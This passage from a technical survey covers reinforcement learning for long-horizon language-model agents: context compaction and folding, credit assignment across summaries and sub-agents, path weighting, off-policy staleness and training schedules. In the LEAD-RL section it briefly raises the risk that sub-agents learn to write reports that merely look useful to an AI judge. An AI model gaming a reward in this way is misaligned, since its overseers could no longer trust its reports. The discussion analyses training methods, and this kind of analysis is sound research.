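Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, objected to treating summaries as ordinary actions. A summary changes what the model sees afterwards, so each weight update also shifts the distribution of later contexts, which they say violates a core assumption of reinforcement learning. This seems too strong in theory, because a policy's actions always affect which states it visits, and the formula above remains valid if every token keeps its own context and the data are on-policy. But the practical concern is sound, since a small change in how the model writes summaries can alter the input to several hundred later turns at once. *FoldAct*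 computes separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens, so that each kind gets its own learning signal.

### Closing finished sub-tasks

SUPO and CompactionRL summarise whenever the window fills up, which may be in the middle of a line of reasoning. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses when to summarise. It calls a "branch" tool with a description of a sub-task, such as finding out where the program reads its settings, and works on the sub-task in a temporary extension of the context. When it finishes, it calls "return" with a short message. The harness then removes the steps between the two calls and keeps the message.

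Sun and colleagues found that a pass/fail reward was not enough to teach this. Models did too much work in the main thread, or stayed in a branch after finishing its sub-task. They therefore added a penalty Q to the reward R of individual tokens:

A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean reward) / standard deviation

Q is −1 for tokens in the main thread once the thread fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch. It is also −1 for a failed tool call, and −0.2 for every token in a branch that a small OpenAI model judges to have strayed from its sub-task. If four of eight episodes succeed, a normal token in a successful episode has an advantage of +1, one in a straying branch has +0.6, and one with the full penalty has −1. In a failed episode the penalties change nothing, because the clipping keeps the total at 0. The model can therefore learn good folding only on tasks that it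 sometimes solves.

| Agent with 36 billion weights | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, window of 327,000 tokens, GRPO | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, window of 32,000, GRPO | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, window of 32,000, GRPO | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, window of 32,000, with penalties | 62.0% | 58.0% |

With the same algorithm, folding beat summaries by 4.0 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 1.4 on the coding tasks. The penalties added another 5.3 and 1.6 points, though the BrowseComp-Plus gain is only eight of 150 test questions. The penalties had a clearer effect on behaviour. On the coding tasks, the share of episodes that finished within the context limit fell from 78% to 61% under plain GRPO but rose to 96% with the penalties.

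The main thread still grows with the number of sub-tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, it took up about 8,000 tokens in episodes that processed over 100,000. If that ratio held, an episode of 10 million tokens would leave a main thread of nearly 800,000. Sun and colleagues did not allow branches within branches, but they suggest multi-layer folding as future work.

*ECHO* (2026) replaces the summary with turns selected from the history. At each compaction, the model chooses up to eight earlier turns, and the harness keeps them along with the latest three. If the model chose turn 30 of the repair, the file path would remain in the context.

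### CompactionRL

Li and colleagues' method, CompactionRL, gives every segment of an episode, including the summaries, the same final reward. Li and colleagues chose not to score summary quality separately, because a hand-written measure may not capture which details the model will need later. Unlike SUPO, the method uses a critic and needs only one episode per task, so an episode with several compactions doesn't delay a whole group of episodes.

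The training program processes each segment separately and places the final reward at its end. Without a correction, a summary would appear to come immediately before the final tests, even if 200 turns followed it. Li and colleagues therefore scale down the advantage that GAE gives within a segment:

A = (γλ)ᴺ · A_local

N is the number of generated tokens in all later segments. Suppose an episode has a single compaction, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.99995.

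| Segment | Generated tokens | Later tokens (N) | Factor | A local advantage of +0.40 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the compaction | 10,000 | 11,000 | 0.58 | +0.23 |
| Summary | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.61 | +0.24 |
| Work after the compaction | 10,000 | 0 | 1 | +0.40 |

The correction gives the final reward the weight it would have had in one continuous text, but it also shrinks everything else in the local advantage. If a bad decision before the compaction lowers the critic's prediction, exact GAE would count the full drop against that decision, but the corrected formula counts only 58% of it. Exact GAE would also include the change in the critic's prediction when the summary replaces the history, which is the most direct estimate of how much the summary helped or hurt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is an approximation. An exact calculation would have to pass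 errors back from later segments to earlier ones, so the program could no longer process the segments in parallel.

They tested the method on a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights. All the results below use a window of 80,000 tokens and up to three compactions. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of tasks that a model solves through a command line.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
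|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| SUPO | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL without training on summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL without the cross-segment correction | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The 200 tasks are a random sample of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The lead over SUPO is about nine tasks, and the correction accounts for about seven of them. Averaging the scores over three test runs reduces the randomness of individual attempts but not the effect of which tasks were sampled. The gain from training on summaries is more convincing because it appeared on both benchmarks and with both models. With GLM-4.7-Flash, it was 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on Terminal-Bench.

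Adding compaction only after training can lower a model's score. After reinforcement learning without compaction, the smaller model scored 52.5% in a single window, but only 48.2% when the researchers switched compaction on. The larger model improved from 58.3% to 62.5% in the same test.

During training, the summaries grew longer and more detailed if their tokens counted in the update, and shorter if they didn't. They presumably changed even when their tokens were ignored because the same weights produce everything the model writes. Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 rate summaries from 79 samples on a scale of 0 to 5. The average was 3.52 for CompactionRL and 3.30 for the model trained without compaction, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.02 to 0.42. In one of the poor summaries, an old database failure appeared as the current test result, although a later run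 had passed. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

A longer window is an alternative to better summaries. Li and colleagues trained the same model without compaction in a window of 160,000 tokens, and it scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 66.4% for CompactionRL. The comparison is not quite even, because CompactionRL's four windows of 80,000 tokens can hold up to twice as much in total. The CompactionRL model lost its advantage when it had a single window of 160,000 tokens and no compaction, scoring 61.8%.

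### Many more than three compactions

Li and colleagues use CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion weights, so they evidently consider it practical at scale. However, their experiments provide little evidence about repeated summarising. The trained model scored 59.1% with no compaction allowed, 65.3% with one and 66.4% with three, so most of the benefit came from the first. The training episodes were also fairly short. In the GLM-4.5-Air run, the model generated 442 million tokens over 11,092 episodes, or about 40,000 per episode. Wang and colleagues also use compaction in their training runs, which have much longer episodes.

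If each segment adds 70,000 new tokens, an episode of 1 million distinct tokens needs about 14 compactions, one of 10 million about 143, and one of 100 million about 1,430. If each compaction has a 1% chance of losing information essential to the task, 87% of the 1-million-token episodes would avoid such a loss, compared with 24% of the 10-million-token episodes and almost none of the 100-million-token episodes. At the loss rate estimated for *MemAgent*, 61% of the 100-million-token episodes would avoid it. These figures are extrapolations and leave out the model's ability to find lost information again. They suggest that a loss rate too low to notice over three compactions could determine whether an episode with a thousand compactions succeeds.

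### RECAP

A more direct signal for summaries would help, because a final reward arrives long after most of them. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, start from the principle that a good summary should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. After a compaction, the model continues with the compressed context. The training program then takes the tokens it generated up to the next compaction and computes how probable they would have been with the full history. The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the generated tokens:

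D = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)]

For each position t, v runs over all possible next tokens. The probability of v is p(v) given the compressed context and q(v) given the full context. If p and q are always equal, D is zero.

Suppose the next token determines whether the model opens the live settings file or the copy in the repository. With the full history, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The summary omits the path, so with the compressed context both probabilities are 0.5. The divergence at this token is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51.

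Differentiating D gives two learning signals. The first rewards the summary with −D, so a summary that changes later behaviour less gets a higher reward. The second applies to the actions after the compaction and gives each generated token the advantage log(q/p). In the example, that advantage is +0.59 if the model opens the live file and −1.61 if it opens the copy. The model with the full history acts as a teacher for the same model with less information. Jiang and colleagues multiply both signals by a small weight and add them to the usual GRPO advantage. They estimate D from the sampled tokens only, so the method needs no extra episodes.

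They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, with a window of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| With the summary signal only | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| With the action signal only | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| RECAP (both signals) | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| GRPO without compaction, window of 128,000 | 63.8% | 55.5% |

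The gains over GRPO are 4.6 and 4.3 points, and on SWE-bench Verified the gain is larger than the sum of the two separate effects. This makes sense if the signals have different effects. Training on the action signal can instil a habit, such as checking which file is live, but it can't restore a path that the summary left out. The coding gain looks fragile because it depends on the weight. Of the four weights that Jiang and colleagues tried, two scored slightly below plain GRPO in the final test. They chose the best weight on a separate set of 100 problems rather than by test score.

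The method has two limitations in very long episodes. First, the teacher has to read the old history and the new segment together, which can take nearly twice the working window. This is easy if the working window is 32,000 tokens and the model can handle a larger one, but impossible if the working window is already the model's maximum. Second, each summary is judged only on what happens before the next compaction. If the model in the repair example compacted its history again in turn 170, the missing path would not yet have done any harm. The teacher for the second compaction would not have the path either, because its "full" history begins with the first summary. Only the final reward could then penalise the omission.

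### When the old behaviour was wrong

In the original repair example, the model wrongly concludes in turn 40 that the retry queue is at fault. If it still had the full history after the point of compaction, it would probably keep rewriting the queue. A summary that described the diagnosis as unproven might lead it to check the payment records, but RECAP would penalise that summary for changing the model's behaviour.

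The task reward counteracts this only if some episodes in the group succeed. If all eight fail, the only signal left favours the behaviour that led to the failures. Most groups fail on hard tasks, which are also where a model most needs to question its earlier conclusions.

Some evidence suggests that inherited mistakes do harm. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding assistants in a simulated world for 30 hours and reset their context every hour, so that only written notes carried over. Performance improved after the researchers deleted a false belief from the notes. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but the notes served the same purpose as a summary. Li and colleagues also found poor summaries that recorded a failed test correctly but passed on a wrong explanation for it.

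RECAP's aim is less conservative than it first appears, because the teacher sees the new test results as well as the old history and may abandon the diagnosis when they contradict it. To allow the same change of mind, a summary must keep the evidence for and against the retry queue, not just the conclusion. The method therefore preserves how the model responds to new information, including any reluctance to reconsider.

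Whether that is worth preserving depends on how well the model works with its full history. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 49.2% on BrowseComp-Plus with a window of 128,000 tokens and 40.7% with compaction, so the full history made it a better teacher. But in Li and colleagues' tests, GLM-4.5-Air scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a window of 160,000 tokens and 59.8% with compaction. A student would learn much less from a teacher that performs no better than it does, and a long history full of abandoned attempts could even make the teacher worse.

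## Turning a branching episode into training samples

Compaction splits the record of an episode into separate texts, and sub-agents and repeated calls split it further. Before the optimiser can use the episode, the training program has to match each response to the context the model had when generating it, select the responses to train on, and decide how much weight to give each one.

### A small tree

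A shorter version of the double-charge repair has 170 turns of 500 generated tokens each. In turn 20, the model writes a malformed tool call, and the harness discards it and repeats the request. In turn 40, the main agent sends a sub-agent to read the payment logs. The sub-agent works for 30 turns in its own context and returns a report. After turn 90, the window is full, so the model writes a 1,000-token summary and the harness starts a new context from it. The main agent submits its work in turn 170.

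Each request either extends an earlier one or starts from a different context, so the requests form a tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is a text that the model read and wrote.

| Path | Contents | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Final work | Summary as input, then turns 91 to 170 | 40,000 |
| Summary | Turns 1 to 90, then the summary | 46,000 |
| Discarded call | Turns 1 to 19, then the malformed call | 10,000 |
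| Sub-agent | Its instructions, then its own 30 turns | 15,000 |

The paths add up to 111,000 tokens, but the model generated only 101,500, because the first 19 turns are on two paths.

The policy gradient needs each token's probability in the context where the model chose it, so the pieces should not be joined into one text, even though that would be simpler. Suppose a summary leaves out which settings file is live, and in turn 120 the model, working from that summary, edits the wrong copy, a choice it gave a probability of 0.5. In the joined text, turn 120 follows the full history, including the correct path, and the same model gives that choice a probability of only 0.1. The ratio of new to old probability would be 0.2 although the weights have not changed. If the episode failed, clipping would remove the choice from the update, as if training had already made it less likely.

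### Recording tokens and building the tree

QwenGyre, the training system of Wang and colleagues, keeps these contexts separate. A proxy between the harness and the model records the exact input and output tokens of every call, along with the probability of each output token.

The record must include the tokens as well as the text, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "having" as "h" and "aving". When the harness sends the text back in the next request, the tokeniser may split it into "hav" and "ing". The system joins two calls into one sample only if the second begins with exactly the tokens of the first. When the researchers trained a coding agent this way, only 36% of episodes became a single sample, and the average episode produced 2.41 samples.

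QwenGyre reduces such breaks by reusing the recorded tokens when the text of a new request matches an earlier path. It also restores the original form of tool calls that the harness has reformatted. He et al. warn that substituting tokens is safe only if the model read the substitutes when it generated its response. Otherwise the program again trains the model on a response paired with a context the model never had.

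The recorded probabilities matter because the program that generates text and the program that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same weights. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying each token's loss (its contribution to the quantity that training minimises) by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a limit.

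QwenGyre then attaches each request to the path it extends and stores only the new part. A request that matches no earlier path starts at the root. Merging shared histories also avoids repeated work. *AgentJet* (2026) reports that merging made policy updates 6.25 times faster on average on one workload, and that more aggressive merging was faster still but did not keep an exact record.

The program then masks everything in each call that the model did not generate during that call, including messages that the harness inserted as if the model had written them. The summary is a target on the path where the model wrote it, but it is only context in turn 91. The sub-agent's report is likewise only context for the main agent.

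### Choosing at most five paths

A long episode can have many leaves, so Wang and colleagues train on at most five paths per episode. They take the main agent's task work first, then its summaries, then the sub-agents' task work, then the sub-agents' summaries. Within each category, they draw each path with probability proportional to how many unused trainable tokens it has. They then mask the whole path for later draws, so each shared token counts only once.

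In the small tree, the discarded call and the final work fall into the same category. The final work has an 80% chance of coming before the discarded call, but both are included. The summary path comes next and contributes 36,500 tokens, because turns 1 to 19 have already been counted. The sub-agent comes last. Each of the 101,500 generated tokens enters the update exactly once.

If the training samples include the discarded call and the episode succeeds, the update makes that malformed call more likely. Song and colleagues remove such dead ends by keeping only the path with the longest valid continuation in each stretch between compactions. They also discard episodes with too many branches, which usually come from repeated failures.

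The limit of five paths starts to matter in longer episodes. At the earlier estimate of 14 compactions for 1 million distinct tokens, the main agent would have 15 paths. The program would drop ten of them, along with every sub-agent path. If a dropped path contained the decisive mistake, the update would penalise only the work in the paths that were kept. The final segment would always be included and, if all segments were equally long, would have a fifth of the episode's weight instead of a fifteenth. The random draws would include different earlier segments in other episodes, but extrapolating to 10 million tokens, with about 143 compactions, each episode would train on only 3.5% of the main agent's paths.

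Wang and colleagues compared limits of one and five paths with no limit over 42 updates of their smaller model. A limit of five gave about the same training scores as no limit and took 74.8% as much computing time per update. A limit of one took only 41.4% as much time, but scores were lower and the gradients were larger. In the small tree, a limit of one would usually exclude everything before the compaction, which may explain the lower scores.

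Song and colleagues train on the main agent's work from every segment but leave out summaries and sub-agents, because they consider it unclear how much credit these deserve for the final result. Their 30-billion-parameter model still gained 10 to 15 points, depending on the harness, on ClawGym-Bench, a set of general assistant tasks. The main agent's earlier work may therefore matter more for training than summaries and sub-agents do, though the benchmark's tasks are probably much shorter than building a repository.

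### Weighting paths, tokens and episodes

The program must also set how much each path contributes to the update. Suppose a batch contains two episodes, P and Q. P has one path with 20,000 generated tokens, and Q has ten paths with 8,000 generated tokens each, none of them shared between paths.

| Average taken over | Share of P | Share of Q | Weight of a token in Q compared with one in P |
|---|---|---|---|
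| Paths | 9% | 91% | 2.5 times |
| Tokens | 20% | 80% | Equal |
| Episodes | 50% | 50% | One quarter |

Averaging per path gives more weight to episodes with many compactions or sub-agents, even if the extra paths come only from different token boundaries. It also gives more weight to each token in a short path. If a segment of work has 10,000 tokens and the summary that follows is a separate sample of 1,000, each summary token gets ten times the weight of a work token.

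Averaging per token gives long episodes more influence, which is consistent with the policy gradient because it does not divide by episode length. But a few long failures can dominate a batch, and He et al. found that many long failed samples could make training unstable.

Averaging per episode prevents this by giving every attempt the same total weight, but it also makes training push less hard against long failures than against short ones. If P and Q both fail with the same advantage, each token in Q gets only a quarter of the penalty that each token in P gets. A decision in a million-token episode would have a hundredth of the weight of one in a 10,000-token episode.

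The number of paths can also distort the advantage. If Q succeeds and P fails, the mean reward is 0.5 when each episode counts once, but 0.91 when each path does. Counting paths therefore lowers Q's advantage from 0.5 to 0.09, before any division by the standard deviation. He et al. found that two of four training frameworks averaged rewards over episodes and the other two over samples. They recommend averaging over episodes, because a change in token boundaries should not alter the expected reward.

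In CompactionRL, Li and colleagues weight every token equally. They argue against averaging per segment, but did not test averaging per episode. Without equal weighting, GLM-4.5-Air's score fell from 66.4% to 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 26.2% to 21.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The lower scores are practically the same as before reinforcement learning, so the model lost nearly all the benefit of training.

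Wang and colleagues average over the selected tokens within each episode and then over episodes, but they report no comparison with other weightings. The closest direct test comes from He and colleagues, who trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent with GRPO. When they calculated advantages over episodes, the validation score was 33.1% with an average per token and 38.2% with an average per episode. When they calculated advantages over samples and averaged per token, the score was 35.0%, so switching only the advantage calculation from samples to episodes did not help.

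The two experiments are compatible, because one supports averaging per token over averaging per segment, and the other supports averaging per episode over averaging per token. Averaging per path therefore has the weakest support. The evidence for averaging per episode is modest because it comes from one small model, and it may not carry over to CompactionRL, which uses a critic and one episode per task. None of these experiments compares all three averages, and neither weighting test used million-token episodes.

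### Credit for sub-agents

In the repair example, suppose the sub-agent correctly reports that the payment records contain duplicates, but the main agent ignores the report and rewrites the retry queue, and the tests fail. QwenGyre gives every selected path the advantage of the whole episode, so the update makes the sub-agent's correct report less likely. The update also affects the main agent if both use the same weights.

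Moonshot trained only the main agent in Agent Swarm, partly to avoid this problem. *Kimi K2.5* says that a correct final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent worked well, and that training both roles together can be unstable. The sub-agents run on a fixed earlier version of the model, and their reports count as observations, like tool outputs. The main agent gets a bonus for starting sub-agents, which keeps it from falling back on working alone, and another for subtasks they complete, which discourages it from starting sub-agents needlessly. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the coordinating model, and rewards it for low cost and workable plans as well as for results.

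The disadvantage is that the sub-agents don't improve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, makes this point about Puppeteer, an earlier system with fixed sub-agents. If developers later use the updated weights for both roles, the main agent also has to work with sub-agents that behave differently from the ones it trained with.

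*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains both roles together but filters the credit that sub-agents inherit. Its method, LEAD-RL, uses a language model to judge each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the sub-agent's instructions, its report and its search results, but not the main agent's final answer. With 4 successes in a group of 16, the filtered advantages are as follows.

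| Judgement of the report | Episode succeeds | Episode fails |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1.73 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

The method then divides these values by the number of sub-agents in the episode with nonzero advantage, so that starting more sub-agents does not enlarge the update. The main agent keeps the unfiltered advantage. In the failed repair, the sub-agent's correct report would get 0 instead of −0.58, so it would be neither penalized nor rewarded. If all 16 episodes failed, neither role would learn anything.

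The judge's opinion acts much like a reward, although Wu and colleagues stress that the correctness of the final answer is the only team reward. Suppose a report has no influence on the result. With shared credit, its advantages average zero, since a quarter of the episodes give +1.73 and three-quarters give −0.58. If the judge always calls the report helpful, the negative values become zero and the average rises to +0.43. Sub-agents could therefore learn to write reports that merely look useful. To limit errors, the method treats any judgement with confidence below 0.8 as neutral.

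On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, LEAD-RL scored 2.49 points higher than joint training with shared credit. It also took 24.5% fewer sequential steps, counting only the longest-running sub-agent when several worked in parallel. This is reasonable evidence that training should not penalize a useful sub-agent for the whole team's failure when its report can be checked separately. Such checks are easier for a factual question with a known answer than for a software repair with many valid solutions.

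Sometimes the sub-agent fails because its instructions were poor. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), sub-agents can ask the main agent for changes while they work. The training method traces these requests back to the main agent's earlier decisions and uses them as a learning signal alongside the final reward. For example, if the sub-agent in the repair had to ask for access to the payment database, the main agent could learn from the request that it should have granted access at the start.

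## Out-of-date data and idle processors

Long episodes finish at widely different times. If the trainer waits for the slowest ones, many processors have little to do. If it keeps updating the model while they run, it later trains on actions from out-of-date versions of the model.

### How far an episode falls behind

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) estimates the largest policy lag, in updates, as the time to generate the longest episode divided by the time per update, rounded up. Any time the finished episode spends waiting adds to this lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) calls the two parts generation staleness and waiting staleness. Better scheduling can shorten the wait, but generation staleness builds up for as long as the episode runs.

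In the repository-building runs, Wang and colleagues updated their larger model 48 times in 75.42 hours, or once every 1.57 hours. At that pace, an episode that can span at most eight updates can last about 12.6 hours. An episode of 10 million tokens, generated in sequence at 50 tokens a second, would take about 56 hours and span about 35 updates.

This extrapolation assumes that updates continue at the same rate. To complete a batch of 512 episodes every 1.57 hours when each episode takes 56 hours, a system would have to run about 18,000 episodes at once. With fewer processors, updates come less often and the lag falls, but training takes longer. Limiting the lag to eight updates would allow at most one update every seven hours, so 48 updates would take two weeks instead of three days.

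### Importance weights over a million tokens

The token ratios in PPO and GRPO come from a statistical correction called importance weighting. If the old model chose an action with probability 0.2 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.3, the old data contain the action too rarely, so each occurrence gets a weight of 1.5. The exact weight of a whole episode is the product of these ratios over all its generated tokens:

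w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

If every ratio in an episode is 1.001, the weight is about 2.7 after 1,000 tokens, about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens, and a number with more than 430 digits after a million tokens.

The problem remains even though, in practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below. Suppose the ratios average exactly 1 and vary independently by about 1%. The table shows the weight of a typical episode and the effective sample size, which Piché and colleagues use to measure how much of a weighted sample is still useful. This size is (Σw)² / (N · Σw²) for N episodes with weights w, and equals 100% when all the weights are the same.

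| Generated tokens | Typical weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 37% |
| 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴² % |

The last figure is for an unlimited number of episodes. In a batch of 512, one episode would have nearly all the weight.

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by using only each token's own ratio. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the token ratio as biased with low variance and the full product as unbiased with high variance. The token ratio is biased because it ignores how likely the new model is to reach that point. In the double-charge repair, suppose the old model usually chose the retry queue in turn 40 and the new one rarely does. The 260 turns spent rewriting the queue still count almost fully, even though the new model would seldom get there. *Rethinking Importance Sampling* proposes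 a cumulative ratio, which doesn't have this bias and varies less than the full product. But this ratio accumulates over the preceding tokens, so it still becomes unmanageable towards the end of a million-token episode.

Even a single token's ratio can be extreme, so training programs limit it. Piché and colleagues cap token weights at 5, as do Wang and colleagues. If the probability of an action has risen from 0.01 to 0.2, its correct weight is 20, but the cap reduces it to 5. The update then gives too little weight to actions that have recently become much more likely.

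PPO's clipping acts only in the direction that the advantage favours. If a token in a failed episode has a ratio of 50, PPO keeps it and multiplies its penalty by 50. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) drop every token whose ratio is outside a fixed range, whatever its advantage. The range was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics with tools and 0.2 to 4 for coding. They calculate the ratio from the probabilities recorded during generation, so the trainer doesn't need copies of all the old versions of the model. Dropping these tokens adds another bias, because the update ignores the tokens on which the old and new models differ most.

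### Averaging the ratio over the episode

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response. As *HISPO* (2026) explains, this is their geometric mean:

s = (ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T)^(1/T)

ρₜ is the ratio of token t, and T is the number of tokens. If every ratio is 1.001, s is 1.001 at any length. GSPO multiplies all the tokens by s and clips the response as a unit.

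The average no longer corrects for how much the probability of the response has changed. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that a short response and a much longer one can get the same weight even though their probabilities have changed by exponentially different amounts. If every token's ratio is 1.001, a 1,000-token answer has become about e times as likely and a million-token episode about e⁹⁹⁹ times as likely, yet both get a weight of 1.001.

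Averaging can also hide a large local change. Suppose the new model is twice as likely to produce each token in one 500-token turn and has not changed elsewhere. Then s is 1.007 for an episode of 50,000 tokens and 1.002 for one of 150,000.

Wang and colleagues use the average only to decide whether to keep an episode. They drop a successful episode if s exceeds 1.005 and a failed one if s is below 0.995. They weight each remaining token by its own ratio, capped at 5. In the example, they would keep a successful episode of 150,000 tokens and drop one of 50,000, although the same turn had changed by the same amount in both. When a million-token episode crosses the limit, the update loses all of that episode's selected tokens.

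Importance weights may matter little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared a close variant of GSPO with and without them on mathematics problems, using a model with 30 billion parameters. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO works mainly because it clips whole responses. This evidence is preliminary and comes from much shorter episodes.

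### Schedules for generation and training

With a shared pool, all processors generate episodes until the last episode finishes, then train for one or more updates, then generate again with the new weights. Capacity is wasted while the last few episodes finish. Piché and colleagues measured a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100 processor and found that its total output rose almost in proportion to the number of texts it generated at once, up to 128. A processor finishing two or three long episodes therefore does only a small fraction of the work it could do.

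Dividing the processors into fixed pools, one for generation and one for training, lets both run at the same time. But if episodes take hours, the training processors can spend much of that time waiting for a complete batch, and they cannot switch to generation. Starting more episodes in advance would keep them busier, but the data would be more out of date by the time they trained on it.

AReaL and PipelineRL update the weights mid-episode. The generating processors pause briefly, load the new weights and continue each text where it stopped. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the same method in a large training run. One episode then contains tokens from several versions of the model, and the earliest tokens are the most out of date while the last are almost current. The recorded probability of each token is still its probability under the version that generated it.

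Piché and colleagues used PipelineRL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 48 processors for generation and 80 for training. The model reached the same rewards about twice as fast as it did under a schedule that alternated between generating data and making 32 updates. Some tokens were more than 50,000 samples, or about 49 updates, out of date, but the effective sample size was similar to that of an alternating schedule with eight updates per round.

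After a weight change, the server normally keeps its cached intermediate results for the earlier text, although the old weights produced them. In one test with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, recomputing the cache brought the generated text only slightly closer to what the newest model would produce. The effect of keeping the old cache over a million tokens is unknown, but each compaction limits it because the server has to process the rebuilt context with the current weights.

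A system can also stop generation altogether during training and resume the partial episodes in the next round, as Moonshot does for Kimi K3. This frees every processor for training, but the system has to save the state of each episode, including its files and running programs. Wang and colleagues found no general way to do this with harnesses whose internal workings they could not change. If a model call goes unanswered for too long, the harness may time out, and the episode fails for reasons unrelated to the model's decisions.

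### Elastic scheduling in QwenGyre

QwenGyre lets the harnesses continue and moves processors between generation and training in small groups, called cells. The main experiments with the smaller model used eight cells of four servers, each able to serve 144 episodes at once. In one configuration, a cycle runs as follows:

1. The scheduler releases 1,792 episodes, or three and a half batches. The cells run 1,152 of them, and the other 640 wait.
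2. When no more than 1,008 episodes are unfinished or waiting, seven cells can serve them all. If enough complete groups are also ready, the first cell switches to training.
3. The proxy redirects that cell's model calls to the other cells. The harnesses and their files stay where they are.
4. The cell starts computing gradients on finished groups before the batch is complete, and further cells join as more episodes end.
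5. After three updates, all cells receive the new weights. Unfinished episodes use them for their remaining calls, and the scheduler releases another 1,536 episodes.

Switching a cell to training takes 8.5 seconds on average and switching it back takes 3.5, which is negligible compared with episodes lasting hours.

The average lag under this schedule is

E[d] = φ + (μ − 1)/2

μ is the number of updates between two releases of new weights, and φ is the number of extra batches that the scheduler releases in advance. Here μ is 3 and φ is 0.5. Without the extra half batch, the three updates would have lags of 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. The half batch raises the mean to 1.5. Fixed pools reach the same mean with one update per release and one and a half extra batches, and a shared pool does so with four updates and no extra episodes. The formula measures lag from the moment a group enters the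 queue, so it doesn't give the lag of each model call.

Wang and colleagues compared the schedules with equal numbers of processors and the same average lag. For the larger model, 48 updates took 75.42 hours with QwenGyre, 91.47 with a shared pool and 134.55 with fixed pools. Training scores were about the same under all three. QwenGyre was only 1.21 times as fast as the shared pool, probably because many episodes ended close together near the time limit and few cells became free early.

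Shorter tests with the smaller model, on 32 servers, show which changes helped.

| Schedule | Hours for 12 updates |
|---|---|
| Fixed pools, 16 servers for training and 16 for generation | 25.1 |
| Fixed pools, 8 for training and 24 for generation | 27.0 |
| Fixed pools of 16, training starts before the batch is complete | 22.2 |
| Shared pool | 23.2 |
| 28 shared servers and 4 that only generate, with the early start | 19.2 |
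| QwenGyre, eight cells | 16.1 |

Moving servers from training to generation slowed training, even though the training servers had been waiting for data. Episodes tended to finish in clusters, and the smaller training pool took longer to process each cluster, which delayed the next release of episodes. Using four large cells instead of eight small ones added only 2.2% to QwenGyre's time.

With elastic scheduling, the smaller model trained 1.38 to 1.57 times as fast as with fixed pools and 1.36 to 1.85 times as fast as with a shared pool across three kinds of task. Wang and colleagues built and tuned all three schedules themselves, so the exact factors need independent confirmation. Elastic scheduling uses processors better at a given lag, but it can't make a 56-hour episode finish sooner.

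### One episode per task

QwenGyre still has to wait for the slowest of 16 episodes before it can calculate any advantage in the group. With the smaller model, this adds about an hour to the average episode. Li and colleagues note that compaction lengthens the wait because it makes episode durations vary more.

Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), from Hou and colleagues, removes this wait by running one episode per task, so each episode can enter training as soon as it finishes. A critic estimates the expected reward in place of the group mean. They train the critic on a large set of examples beforehand, update it twice for every policy update, and freeze its attention layers, which had caused unstable gradients. In their ablations, updating the critic only once per policy update lowered the score on the 2025 AIME problems from 97.3% to 95.0%, and training all the critic's weights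 lowered it to 90.6%.

SAO was tested on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. The model could use Python for mathematics problems and take up to 300 turns on coding tasks. Episodes could reach 128,000 tokens. BeyondAIME is a harder set of competition problems.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | – |
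| GRPO with two-sided masking | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |

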